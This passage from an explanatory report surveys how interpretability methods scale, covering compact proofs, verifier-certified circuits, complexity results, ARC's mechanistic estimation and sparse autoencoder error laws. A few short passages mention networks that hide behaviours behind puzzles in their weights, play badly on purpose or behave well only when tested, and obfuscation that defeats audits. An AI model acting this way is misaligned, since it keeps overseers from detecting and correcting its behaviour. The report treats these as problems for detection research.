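The proofs in the last three rows give a much lower guarantee than the cubic proof, and they took no fewer operations than the basic sub-cubic proof. Their formulas would give them an advantage only in larger models. That advantage would be limited, because the formula in every row below the cubic proof still includes the term v²d. This term comes from the copying step, which Gross and colleagues could not bound without multiplying out its matrices.

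The method for bounding the leftover error matters as much as the explanation. For the same model and the same explanation, with the direct path simplified, a low-compute bound based on differences within each row of a matrix gives a guarantee of 63.3%, while a bound based only on singular values gives 0.0003%.

### How much of the model a proof explains

Unexplained dimensionality, the last column of the table, is the number of separate values that someone would still have to look up to predict the model's behaviour if the explanation's claims about structure are right. Brute force uses no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof needs three 64-by-64 tables, one each for the attention scores, the copying step and the direct path, plus two small tables for position, for a total of 12,800 values, or about 2^14.

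Shorter proofs generally leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that proof length measures understanding. Among proofs of the same kind and length, the guarantee is tighter for models that fit the explanation better. In the clearest case, how closely the attention scores followed a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between models. But across all the strategies, those that use more understanding give weaker guarantees, because they also discard more detail. Gross and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

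### Larger vocabularies and longer inputs

By these formulas, understanding the model saves more computation as the problem grows. If the vocabulary grows a hundredfold, to 6,400 numbers, while the width and input length stay the same, brute force takes 10 billion times as many operations, or about 10^24. The cubic proof takes a million times as many, about 3 × 10^13, and the sub-cubic proof takes 10,000 times as many, about 2 × 10^10.

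Increasing the input from four numbers to ten multiplies the brute-force formula by about 170 billion, the cubic formula by 6.25 and the sub-cubic formula by 2.75. Gross and colleagues checked this kind of growth by training 604 more models on other input lengths and a larger vocabulary. Their counts, rounded to powers of two, fit the cubic and sub-cubic formulas well.

| Numbers read | Vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic guarantee | Sub-cubic operations | Sub-cubic guarantee |
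|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 2^22 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 2^23 | 67.4% |
| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% | 2^24 | 62.2% |

For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much compute as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

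These are not yet proper growth curves, because the tightness of the guarantees isn't constant. The models' true accuracy stays above 99%, but from four numbers to twenty, the cubic guarantee falls by 7 percentage points and the sub-cubic one by 14. Someone who wants a 95% guarantee for twenty numbers would know only that the cubic proof, which takes 2^29 operations, is too weak and that brute force would succeed with 2^148. The best proof could take almost any number of operations in between, and a better idea could bring that below 2^29.

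The exponent also depends on which dimensions grow. These models have 2vd + 4d² + kd parameters. If only the vocabulary grows, the number of parameters eventually rises in proportion to v, so the cubic proof has a scaling exponent of 3 and the sub-cubic proof an exponent of 2. If the width grows in step with the vocabulary, the number of parameters rises as v², and both proofs have an exponent of 1.5. That is below the exponent of about 2 for training compute, but the experiments kept the models at one layer and the input length fixed, and the guarantee may be getting weaker.

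### Structureless noise

Gross and colleagues traced much of the lost tightness to one calculation, the product of four matrices that gives the table of attention scores. Multiplying the matrices out takes about v²d operations, so the shortest proofs have to bound the product without computing it. They separate out the strongest patterns and treat what remains in each matrix as noise.

In the model studied most closely, this noise can't make the model prefer a smaller number. It changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, while increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7. The table below shows the upper limit on the noise that each bounding method gives. The last column divides each limit by 7 to give the largest gap between two numbers that the noise might cancel out.

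| Method | Limit on the noise | Gap it could cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, with some matrices multiplied | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the multiplied noise | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, with no matrices multiplied | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

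With a limit of 97, C can't rule out that the model attends more to 27 than to 40. C therefore works only for sequences in which the largest number is at least 14 above every number that differs from it, which is about 40% of sequences. After worst-case assumptions about the rest of the model, the guarantee was 29%. The last method is useless because it needs a gap of 390, and no two numbers in the vocabulary are that far apart.

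The limits are so loose because they ignore cancellation. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many terms, some positive and some negative. If 100 terms are each randomly +1 or −1, their sum is typically around 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. To use the smaller figure, a proof must show that the terms mostly cancel, and the only known way to show this for these matrices is to multiply them. Each further multiplication adds another sum for which the worst-case limit ignores cancellation.

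Depth makes this much worse. Suppose each layer of a 100-layer network adds an error of 0.001, and later layers leave the size of that error unchanged. If the errors are random and independent, the total grows as the square root of depth and reaches around 0.01. If they all point in the same direction, it reaches 0.1. But if the proof has to allow for every layer doubling the error it receives, its upper bound on the total is about 10^27. Even if each layer can stretch the error by only 10%, the bound is 138. To guarantee a total below 0.01 with doubling, the error from each layer would have to be less than about 10^-32, far smaller than the rounding error in ordinary computer arithmetic.

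Researchers can avoid this by analysing several layers together, but that makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, understandable reason why the noise doesn't build up. If so, a short proof with a tight worst-case guarantee may not exist for those networks, however well people understand everything else. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst-case guarantee as one possible solution.

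### MLPs, group operations and crosscoders

The largest-of-four models have no MLP blocks, which hold many of the parameters in ordinary language models. An MLP's nonlinearity prevents multiplying the matrices together in advance. The first task chosen for extending the work to MLPs was modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. There are p² pairs of inputs, so running all of them through an MLP with h neurons takes at least p²h operations. The MLP has only about ph weights, so a proof that used each weight once would be about p times shorter, but it would need a formula for the neurons' combined output.

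*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the MLP as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. This explanation suits a short proof because mathematicians have general bounds on the error of such sums. A proof can apply one of these bounds to all the neurons together instead of checking every neuron on every pair of inputs.

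Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) studied group operations, a wider class of tasks that includes modular addition, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as the rotations of a cube. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), their more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without making the proof longer. This improves tightness at a given network size but does not establish how fast proof length grows with size.

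In all this work, people wrote the proof strategy by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* sets out a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, the tool in Gross's plan for language models. The proof moves through the network layer by layer, using the rule

error after a layer ≤ (stretch factor × error before it) + new error.

The stretch factor is the most that the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The new error is the gap between the layer's output when given the crosscoder's version of the activations and the crosscoder's version of the next layer. Errors compound as in the 100-layer example. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds are informative within a single MLP layer but useless for the whole model.

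Part of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron, whose nonlinearity keeps their effects from simply adding up. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a typical neuron. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 92% with 25% more reconstruction error. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance after training with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without the penalty.

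The trade-off looked about the same in language models across three orders of magnitude in size. This is encouraging because it suggests that at least one source of error doesn't get harder to reduce in larger models. But the smallest bound on a whole model is still useless, so none of these models has a proof length to plot.

### Circuits certified by verifiers

Neural-network verifiers offer a more automatic kind of proof. Hadad and colleagues use them to certify circuits by placing a copy of the candidate circuit beside the full model, feeding both the same input, and having the verifier prove a bound on the difference between their outputs across a region of inputs. They start with the whole network, remove one component at a time, and keep each removal that the verifier can certify.

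They compared these circuits with ones found by testing only sampled inputs. Each circuit covers small regions around three images. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes, and the times are averages per circuit.

| Task | Parameters | Components | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10,479 | About 30 neurons | 19% | 612 seconds |
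| Aircraft taxiing | About 117,000 | 8 filters | 10% | 180 seconds |
| Everyday objects | About 210,000 | 72 filters | 47% | 2,971 seconds |
| Traffic signs | About 270,000 | 48 filters | 28% | 991 seconds |

Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second, but most of those circuits failed somewhere in the region. All the certified circuits held throughout the region and were only slightly larger. For the digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the sampled ones.

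Run time follows the number of components more closely than the number of parameters, because the algorithm makes one query per component. But these run times are a poor basis for a growth curve, because the components are neurons in one network and filters in the others, the regions and tolerances differ, and the taxiing model ran on different hardware. Hadad and colleagues also limited the main search in each query to 45 seconds. The object-recognition network averaged 41 seconds per query, so its run time may partly reflect that limit.

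Making the regions around the digits ten times wider, from 0.005 to 0.05 in each pixel, also increased the size of the certified circuits from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network, and the time from 677 seconds to 1,700. None of the sampled circuits matched the model across the wider regions. A circuit that matches the model on a wide enough range of inputs may have to include nearly the whole network, and then it explains very little.

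Hadad and colleagues' second guarantee is that the circuit still works when the parts left out of it take any values they could have for inputs in the region. Researchers usually fix those parts at zero or at their average. For the object-recognition network, the verifier took about 90 minutes per circuit to check this guarantee.

Similar tools are starting to work on parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens get the most, across a neighbourhood of inputs. The method tracks the set of values the activations could take as they pass through transformer blocks. It preserves some facts exactly, such as that attention weights add up to one, so cases that violate them don't loosen the bounds.

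Verifying whole language models is still infeasible, for much the same reason as in the compact proofs. After each layer, a verifier has to enclose all the possible activations in a simple shape, which also includes some that can't occur. Ladner and Althoff report that after several layers the enclosure often becomes too large to be informative. They propose verifying each block of the model separately, using boxes as the enclosing shapes. If the outputs from one block's box always fit inside the next block's box, the separate guarantees combine into one for the whole model. The number of checks would then grow only in proportion to the number of blocks.

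The boxes don't fit together yet, because at layer 6 of GPT-2 the one that Ladner and Althoff can handle is about five times too small. Retraining the sparse autoencoder at that layer to be easier to verify helped with part of the problem, lowering the certified limit on its error by about 90%. But when words were swapped for synonyms, the verifier could still guarantee a place in the top twenty for only two or three of the twenty most active features.

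### What hardness results imply

Exactly verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, as Hadad and colleagues note. A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of puzzles that no known method can solve in a practical time in every case. Verification is this hard because ReLUs can carry out logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x) is 1 only when they differ. Someone can therefore build a logic puzzle into a network's weights so that the network outputs 1 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any given network ever outputs 1 could quickly solve all these puzzles.

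*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) develops a complexity theory for finding circuits. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 72 filters, finding the smallest circuit by trying every subset takes 2^72 checks, or about 5 × 10^21. Removing filters one at a time in a single pass takes 72 checks. Adolfi and colleagues also define a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which works but would stop working if at least one of its components were removed. A binary search finds one in about seven checks. Each check may be NP-hard if it has to cover a continuous region.

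These results concern the worst possible network, and trained networks may be much easier. In Hadad and colleagues' final checks on the sampled circuits, the verifier ran out of time in only 1% to 5% of cases, depending on the task. They also searched the digit network for small sets of neurons such that every working circuit must include at least one neuron from each set, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. Calculating that limit is also a hard problem in general, but standard software often solves it in practice. Some of the circuits from the simple one-at-a-time search matched the limit, so they were as small as possible.

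A proof method with a fixed running time gives a loose guarantee on a hard network. The cubic program from the compact proofs, for example, takes about v³k² steps on any one-layer transformer of the right form, including one designed to be hard to analyse. This doesn't contradict any hardness theorem, because the program only has to return a valid bound, which can be close to zero on a difficult network. Only measurements on trained networks can show how loose the bound will be.

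Ordinary training doesn't reward networks for having short proofs, so trained networks could still need long ones. Developers can add such a reward, as Ladner and Althoff did for the autoencoder. But a developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could build a hard puzzle into the weights, so that the behaviour appears only when the input contains the solution. The worst-case results would be directly relevant to such a network.

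## How far estimates short of proof have scaled

A proof has to allow for structureless noise combining in the worst way, and the resulting errors compound from layer to layer. With its mechanistic estimates, ARC aims instead for the best guess that the weights support. For a sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, with no known pattern, the estimate is 0, give or take about 10, whereas a proof would have to allow for anything from −100 to 100. If the terms turn out to be related, the estimate may be badly wrong. ARC's working assumption is that any such relationship has a reason, which researchers can add to the explanation to correct the estimate.

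The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of why this could matter for safety. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^-18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, whereas waiting for a catastrophe takes about 10^18.

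ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because the hundred known outputs count as 1 and the guess of 0 stands for the others. It can rise to 1 only if someone finds a reason in the weights to expect 1 on the other inputs. This caution suits a network that may behave well only when tested, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

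### Competing with random sampling

Averaging s random runs of a network gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by s. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well for the same compute. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation, such that with roughly the compute for s runs,

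(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / s.

The explanation may be at most a constant times as long as the list of weights. Under the rules described so far, it could simply contain the true average. To prevent this, ARC splits the input in two, picks the first part at random and asks for the average over the second. The error is then averaged over all the first parts. Each first part has its own answer, and there are too many for a short explanation to list.

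Suppose a circuit with 100 true-or-false inputs outputs 1 on 49% of the possible input combinations, where a naive analysis predicts 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten inputs matter, 1,024 runs give the exact answer. With a budget of only 512 runs, the estimator would check half of those 1,024 combinations and guess 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

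The principle implies that the explanation's length has a scaling exponent of at most 1, as does the compute for an estimate if the number of runs it is compared with stays fixed. An explanation also has to be found to be useful, so in a stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation in time proportional to training. With 20 tokens of data per parameter, training compute has an exponent of 2, so building the explanation does too. Christiano (2026), ARC's returning executive director, says in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on a method that scales worse than training.

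The estimator doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC considered requiring this, but the estimator's time limit would have to be multiplied by the number of parameters, which adds 1 to the exponent. ARC doesn't expect that much computation to be practical.

### Counting surprise in bits

Surprise accounting is a stricter score that measures how unlikely the network's performance would seem to someone who has the explanation. A result with a one-in-two chance has one bit of surprise, and a result with a one-in-1,024 chance has ten. The total is the surprise of the checks made in the explanation plus any surprise that remains. For example, a network that correctly answers ten yes-or-no questions has ten bits of surprise if nobody can explain it. If a fact about its weights implies all ten answers, and that fact had a one-in-eight chance of being true, the total falls to three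 bits.

Training selects weights that would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the strength of this selection can also be measured in bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection. That number can't exceed the bits needed to store the weights, so an explanation that checks an exponential number of cases fails the test even if every check is correct.

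### AlgZoo

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four simple tasks. ARC has spent longest on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a list of hidden neurons h using the same weights at each step:

new h = ReLU(W × old h + w × latest number).

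After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer.

| Hidden neurons | Numbers read | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Full understanding, with about 40 bits of surprise |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate |

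With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest is the smaller one. The difference between the network's two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ are constant within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches, so the coefficients there have to be nearly equal, and they agree to about one part in 2,048. The network therefore fails only in a sliver beside the line, which covers about one input in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000. This is very close to the measured error rate, which would take tens of thousands of runs to find by sampling.

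The signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them take 14 bits. The comparisons in the four easy regions take 4 more, and the two near-equalities between coefficients take 11 each. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training did, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The analysis also let ARC write down weights for a perfect network, in which one neuron ends with x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and the other with x₀ − x₁.

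The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC no longer regards checking them all as an adequate explanation for the 32-parameter network. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. This gave two estimates that use different amounts of compute, and ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands the network, but it learned enough to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

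For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for features instead. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the latest number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the inputs are 4, 9 and 6, neuron 2 is 0, then 4, then 9, and neuron 4 is 4, then 5, then 0, so their sum is 4, then 9, then 9.

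Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Two of them find the largest number with one earlier number left out, then subtract the latest number. This is useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then becomes the second-largest. ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maximums and is 99% accurate.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network. It also had no way to handle its approximation errors, which grow for the more complicated neurons. Knowing a good algorithm for the task was not enough to deduce that this network gets 95.3% of sequences right. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to deduce the accuracy as efficiently as sampling estimates it. Its open challenge is to match sampling on average over many noisy copies of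 the network, so that a lucky guess for one copy doesn't count.

Readers have since worked out more of the mechanism, including a spiral path through the hidden neurons' values that encodes position. But they measured some of the relationships by running the network, and an estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader reports having solved the network completely with a tool called ATLAS. An AI-written summary attributes every error to two inputs of neighbouring rank being too close together, and gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. The match is a reason to doubt the result, because even a billion random samples would leave the sampled accuracy uncertain by about 0.000007. The two figures probably come from the same inputs, in which case the result would classify observed errors rather than estimate accuracy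 from the weights. The summary also gives no compute figure to compare with sampling, and the code is private.

The results for these three networks can't be used to plot how cost grows with size. ARC reports a total in bits only for the smallest, and a failed attempt has no cost to include. Hidden size and sequence length also increase together, so even a full set of costs wouldn't show which of them makes the problem hard.

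### Wide networks with random weights

ARC has made much more progress on networks that haven't been trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and L hidden layers of n neurons each. They estimate a particular network's average output over random Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs without running the network on any of them.

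Wu and colleagues' method, cumulant propagation, tracks a probability distribution through the network using summary statistics called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the neurons, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the third- and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants according to an exact rule. The ReLU step is harder, so the method approximates it with a series of polynomials and drops the later terms.

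In the simplest case, a neuron's input is Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ReLU sets the negative half to zero, which raises the average to 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If a neuron in the next layer takes two such outputs with weights of 0.5 and −0.3, its average input is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08. The method repeats this for each layer up to the output and uses the higher cumulants to correct for distributions that are no longer quite Gaussian.

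If the method tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error at fixed depth falls as 1/n^K, where n is the width. With K = 3, doubling the width cuts the error by a factor of eight. Wu and colleagues prove that for small enough target errors, their best algorithm needs less compute than sampling, by a factor proportional to n. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but their experiments with ReLU networks closely follow the predicted slopes at large widths.

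These results show how compute grows with network size. At fixed depth, the number of parameters N grows as n². The efficient third-order algorithm takes compute proportional to n³, or N^1.5, and its error falls as n grows. To reach the same error, sampling needs a number of runs proportional to n³, each of which takes compute proportional to n², so its total compute grows as n^5, or N^2.5. Both exponents apply to a standard of accuracy that gets stricter as the network grows.

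At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations, not running time. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

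The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a neuron's input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. With about as much compute as 5,695 runs of the network, their estimates were within 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same compute would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

### The effect of depth

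With eight hidden layers at the same width, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most proportional to (L/n)^K. If so, width helps only as long as it grows faster than depth. If the two grow in proportion, N grows as n³. The third-order algorithm's compute, proportional to L²n³, then grows as N^1.67, and its error no longer falls. Sampling can reach a fixed error with a fixed number of runs, so its compute grows in proportion to N, and it does better for large enough networks.

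The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd set up a competition to improve on these methods, which ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) says "break down as the depth grows". The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. At that width, the third-order method's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32, according to *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the published entries. The fourth-order version ran out of memory. The best methods tended to be refined forms of sampling, so the organizers made the second-phase networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

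L/n fell from 1/8 to 1/64, which lowered the conjectured limit on the third-order error by a factor of 512. The ranking of the methods reversed. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes an entry that propagates third-order cumulants and an approximation to the fourth, and beats sampling by a factor of about 200. Claude wrote all the code for the entry.

That entry also shows why depth takes so much compute. Each ReLU layer makes the distribution less Gaussian in a new way, and the algorithm has to carry every such contribution through all the later layers. Carrying them took 95% of 504aldo's compute, but dropping even one old contribution roughly quadrupled the error. The original algorithm would have used 3.7 times the contest's compute budget, and 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget by compressing the older contributions and reorganizing the arithmetic. Most of that saving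 is in the constant factor, and 504aldo found no way to avoid processing the old contributions again at every layer.

### What trained networks would need

ARC compares the result for random networks to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining problem is to update the estimate after each step of training. Cumulant propagation can't do this alone because it drops high-order relationships between neurons, and training can make some of them important. ARC hopes to supply "advice" that identifies the relationships to keep.

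In their one training experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the accuracy guarantees cover only random weights. ARC has also studied two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. For these, *Competing with sampling* reports a way to encode the necessary advice, but an efficient way to use it only when the hidden layer is vastly wider than the input.

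Another idea is to treat trained weights as a typical random draw from a more structured distribution. The description of that distribution would be a compressed version of the network. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that is hard to reverse.

ARC expects explanations to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and possibly to be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. Christiano says that an explanation of a chess-playing network should predict how often the network beats another program, with less compute than it would take to play the games. Nobody could learn the rules of chess by reading the explanation, but if the network deliberately played badly in some positions, the explanation should predict a lower win rate in those positions.

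### ARC's bet and its critics

Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work as the best single backup. That work rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a search like the one that trains a network could also find an explanation of it. This second bet is about scaling, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

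The history of mathematics is weak evidence for the second bet, because mathematicians choose problems partly because they seem tractable, while training selects networks only for performance. AlgZoo is a more direct test. It includes a 432-parameter network that ordinary training produced easily but ARC has been unable to explain.

Some critics object to the goal itself. One commenter argues that a network's weights determine what it computes but not which outcomes people would find acceptable, so even a perfect estimator needs someone to specify what to estimate. Another asks what would ensure that a loss function built from an explanation keeps its intended meaning. Christiano replies to the second that ARC is starting with precisely defined quantities and has only a partial account of how to handle properties that nobody can define well.

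Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have themselves published some of the most specific doubts. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which people know only through examples, not a formula. Cryptography poses another obstacle, because most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from the code than from running it. If someone did this to a network, looking for an explanation in its weights would be hopeless. ARC's answer is to record the structure as training creates it, but this doesn't help an auditor who receives only the finished weights.

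Winer also says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to correct an estimate. Winer thinks solving some toy examples would be a huge win, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

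## How to measure unexplained variance as dictionaries and models grow

Researchers can already build dictionaries for very large models, which is a practical advantage over proofs and mechanistic estimates. In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a growth curve to the remaining error. Most later studies of dictionary size start from that curve.

### The procedure

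The first step is to choose a layer of the subject model. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, where they expected many features not yet specialized for predicting the next token. They ran the model on passages of 64 tokens and recorded the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each transformer block reads from and adds to. They then trained autoencoders of several widths to reproduce these activations.

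For each token, the autoencoder's encoder gives every dictionary entry a value. A rule called TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry's direction by its value and adds the results. With k = 32, the description of a token always uses 32 entries, whether the dictionary has two thousand or 16 million. Older autoencoders instead penalized the total size of the values, which controls the number of active entries only indirectly and shrinks all the values.

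The number of active entries, k, needs to stay fixed when comparing dictionaries of different widths, because raising k can reduce the error more than adding width does. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At a width of 32,000, raising k from 32 to about 100 reduced the unexplained variance from about 32% to 24%, a bigger improvement than they got from making the dictionary eight times wider.

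The learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step, has to shrink as the dictionary gets wider. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that works falls as one over the square root of the width, so a dictionary 100 times wider needs a rate about ten times smaller. If every dictionary were trained at the same rate, part of the error measured in the widest ones would come from a rate that suited them badly. The last step is to measure the error on activations that were not used to train the autoencoder.

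### What to divide the error by

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers divide it by a baseline. Gao and colleagues divided by the error from always guessing the average activation, which gives the fraction of variance left unexplained. They first rescaled every token's activations to the same length. Without this step, a few tokens can dominate the result. In most layers of GPT-2, the first token's activations are more than ten times as long as the others', so the same percentage error on that token adds more than a hundred times as much to the squared error.

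Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how misleading the unscaled figure can be. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, which autoencoders reproduce almost perfectly. The reported error is then approximately

reported error = (1 − that direction's share of the variance) × error in everything else.

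Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

This is a serious problem for comparisons between models, because the dominant direction's share of the variance is 97% in GPT-2 but 70% in Gemma-2-9B. If dictionaries for both models left 20% of the remaining variance unexplained, the reported errors would be 0.6% and 6%. A curve through those two points would show a tenfold increase unrelated to the difficulty of explaining the larger model. Delisle and Tan suggest removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards.

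Other baselines give different numbers. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of that token's activations, then averages over tokens. For the neuron in the earlier example, with true values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 and reconstructions of 3, 4, 6 and 7, this gives 6.6% instead of 10%. Error figures from different papers therefore can't be plotted on the same curve unless someone recalculates them in the same way.

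### When to stop training

Wider dictionaries take longer to train, and researchers can allow for this in two ways. They can give each autoencoder a compute budget and find the lowest error it can reach within that budget, or they can train every autoencoder until its error stops falling. Gao and colleagues tried both and found fairly clean power laws, but they considered the compute-budget version hard to justify. The lowest error for a given amount of compute is a sensible measure for a language model, because people train it for its predictions. It is less suitable for an autoencoder, which people train for its dictionary, because a wide dictionary makes a low error easier to reach even if its entries are poor.

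Stopping every run after the same number of tokens is worse than either. Koriagin and colleagues' results below show the effect. Each is the best they reached for that width and number of training tokens.

| Training tokens | Unexplained at width 16,000 | Unexplained at width 128,000 | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 36.1% | 32.7% | 0.05 |
| 1.28 billion | 34.7% | 28.0% | 0.10 |

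After 128 million tokens, the narrow dictionary had nearly finished improving, but the wide one still had much more to improve. Stopping training there would make width appear to help half as much as it does.

### The law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to the error after full training, where n is the dictionary width, k is the number of active entries and ln is the natural logarithm:

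error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second doesn't contain n, so it is the floor. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, but the formula fitted much worse without one.

For k = 32, ln k is 3.466. The exponent on n is 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466, or 0.163. The constant in front is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466), or 1.49, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466), or 0.20. The formula becomes

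error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163).

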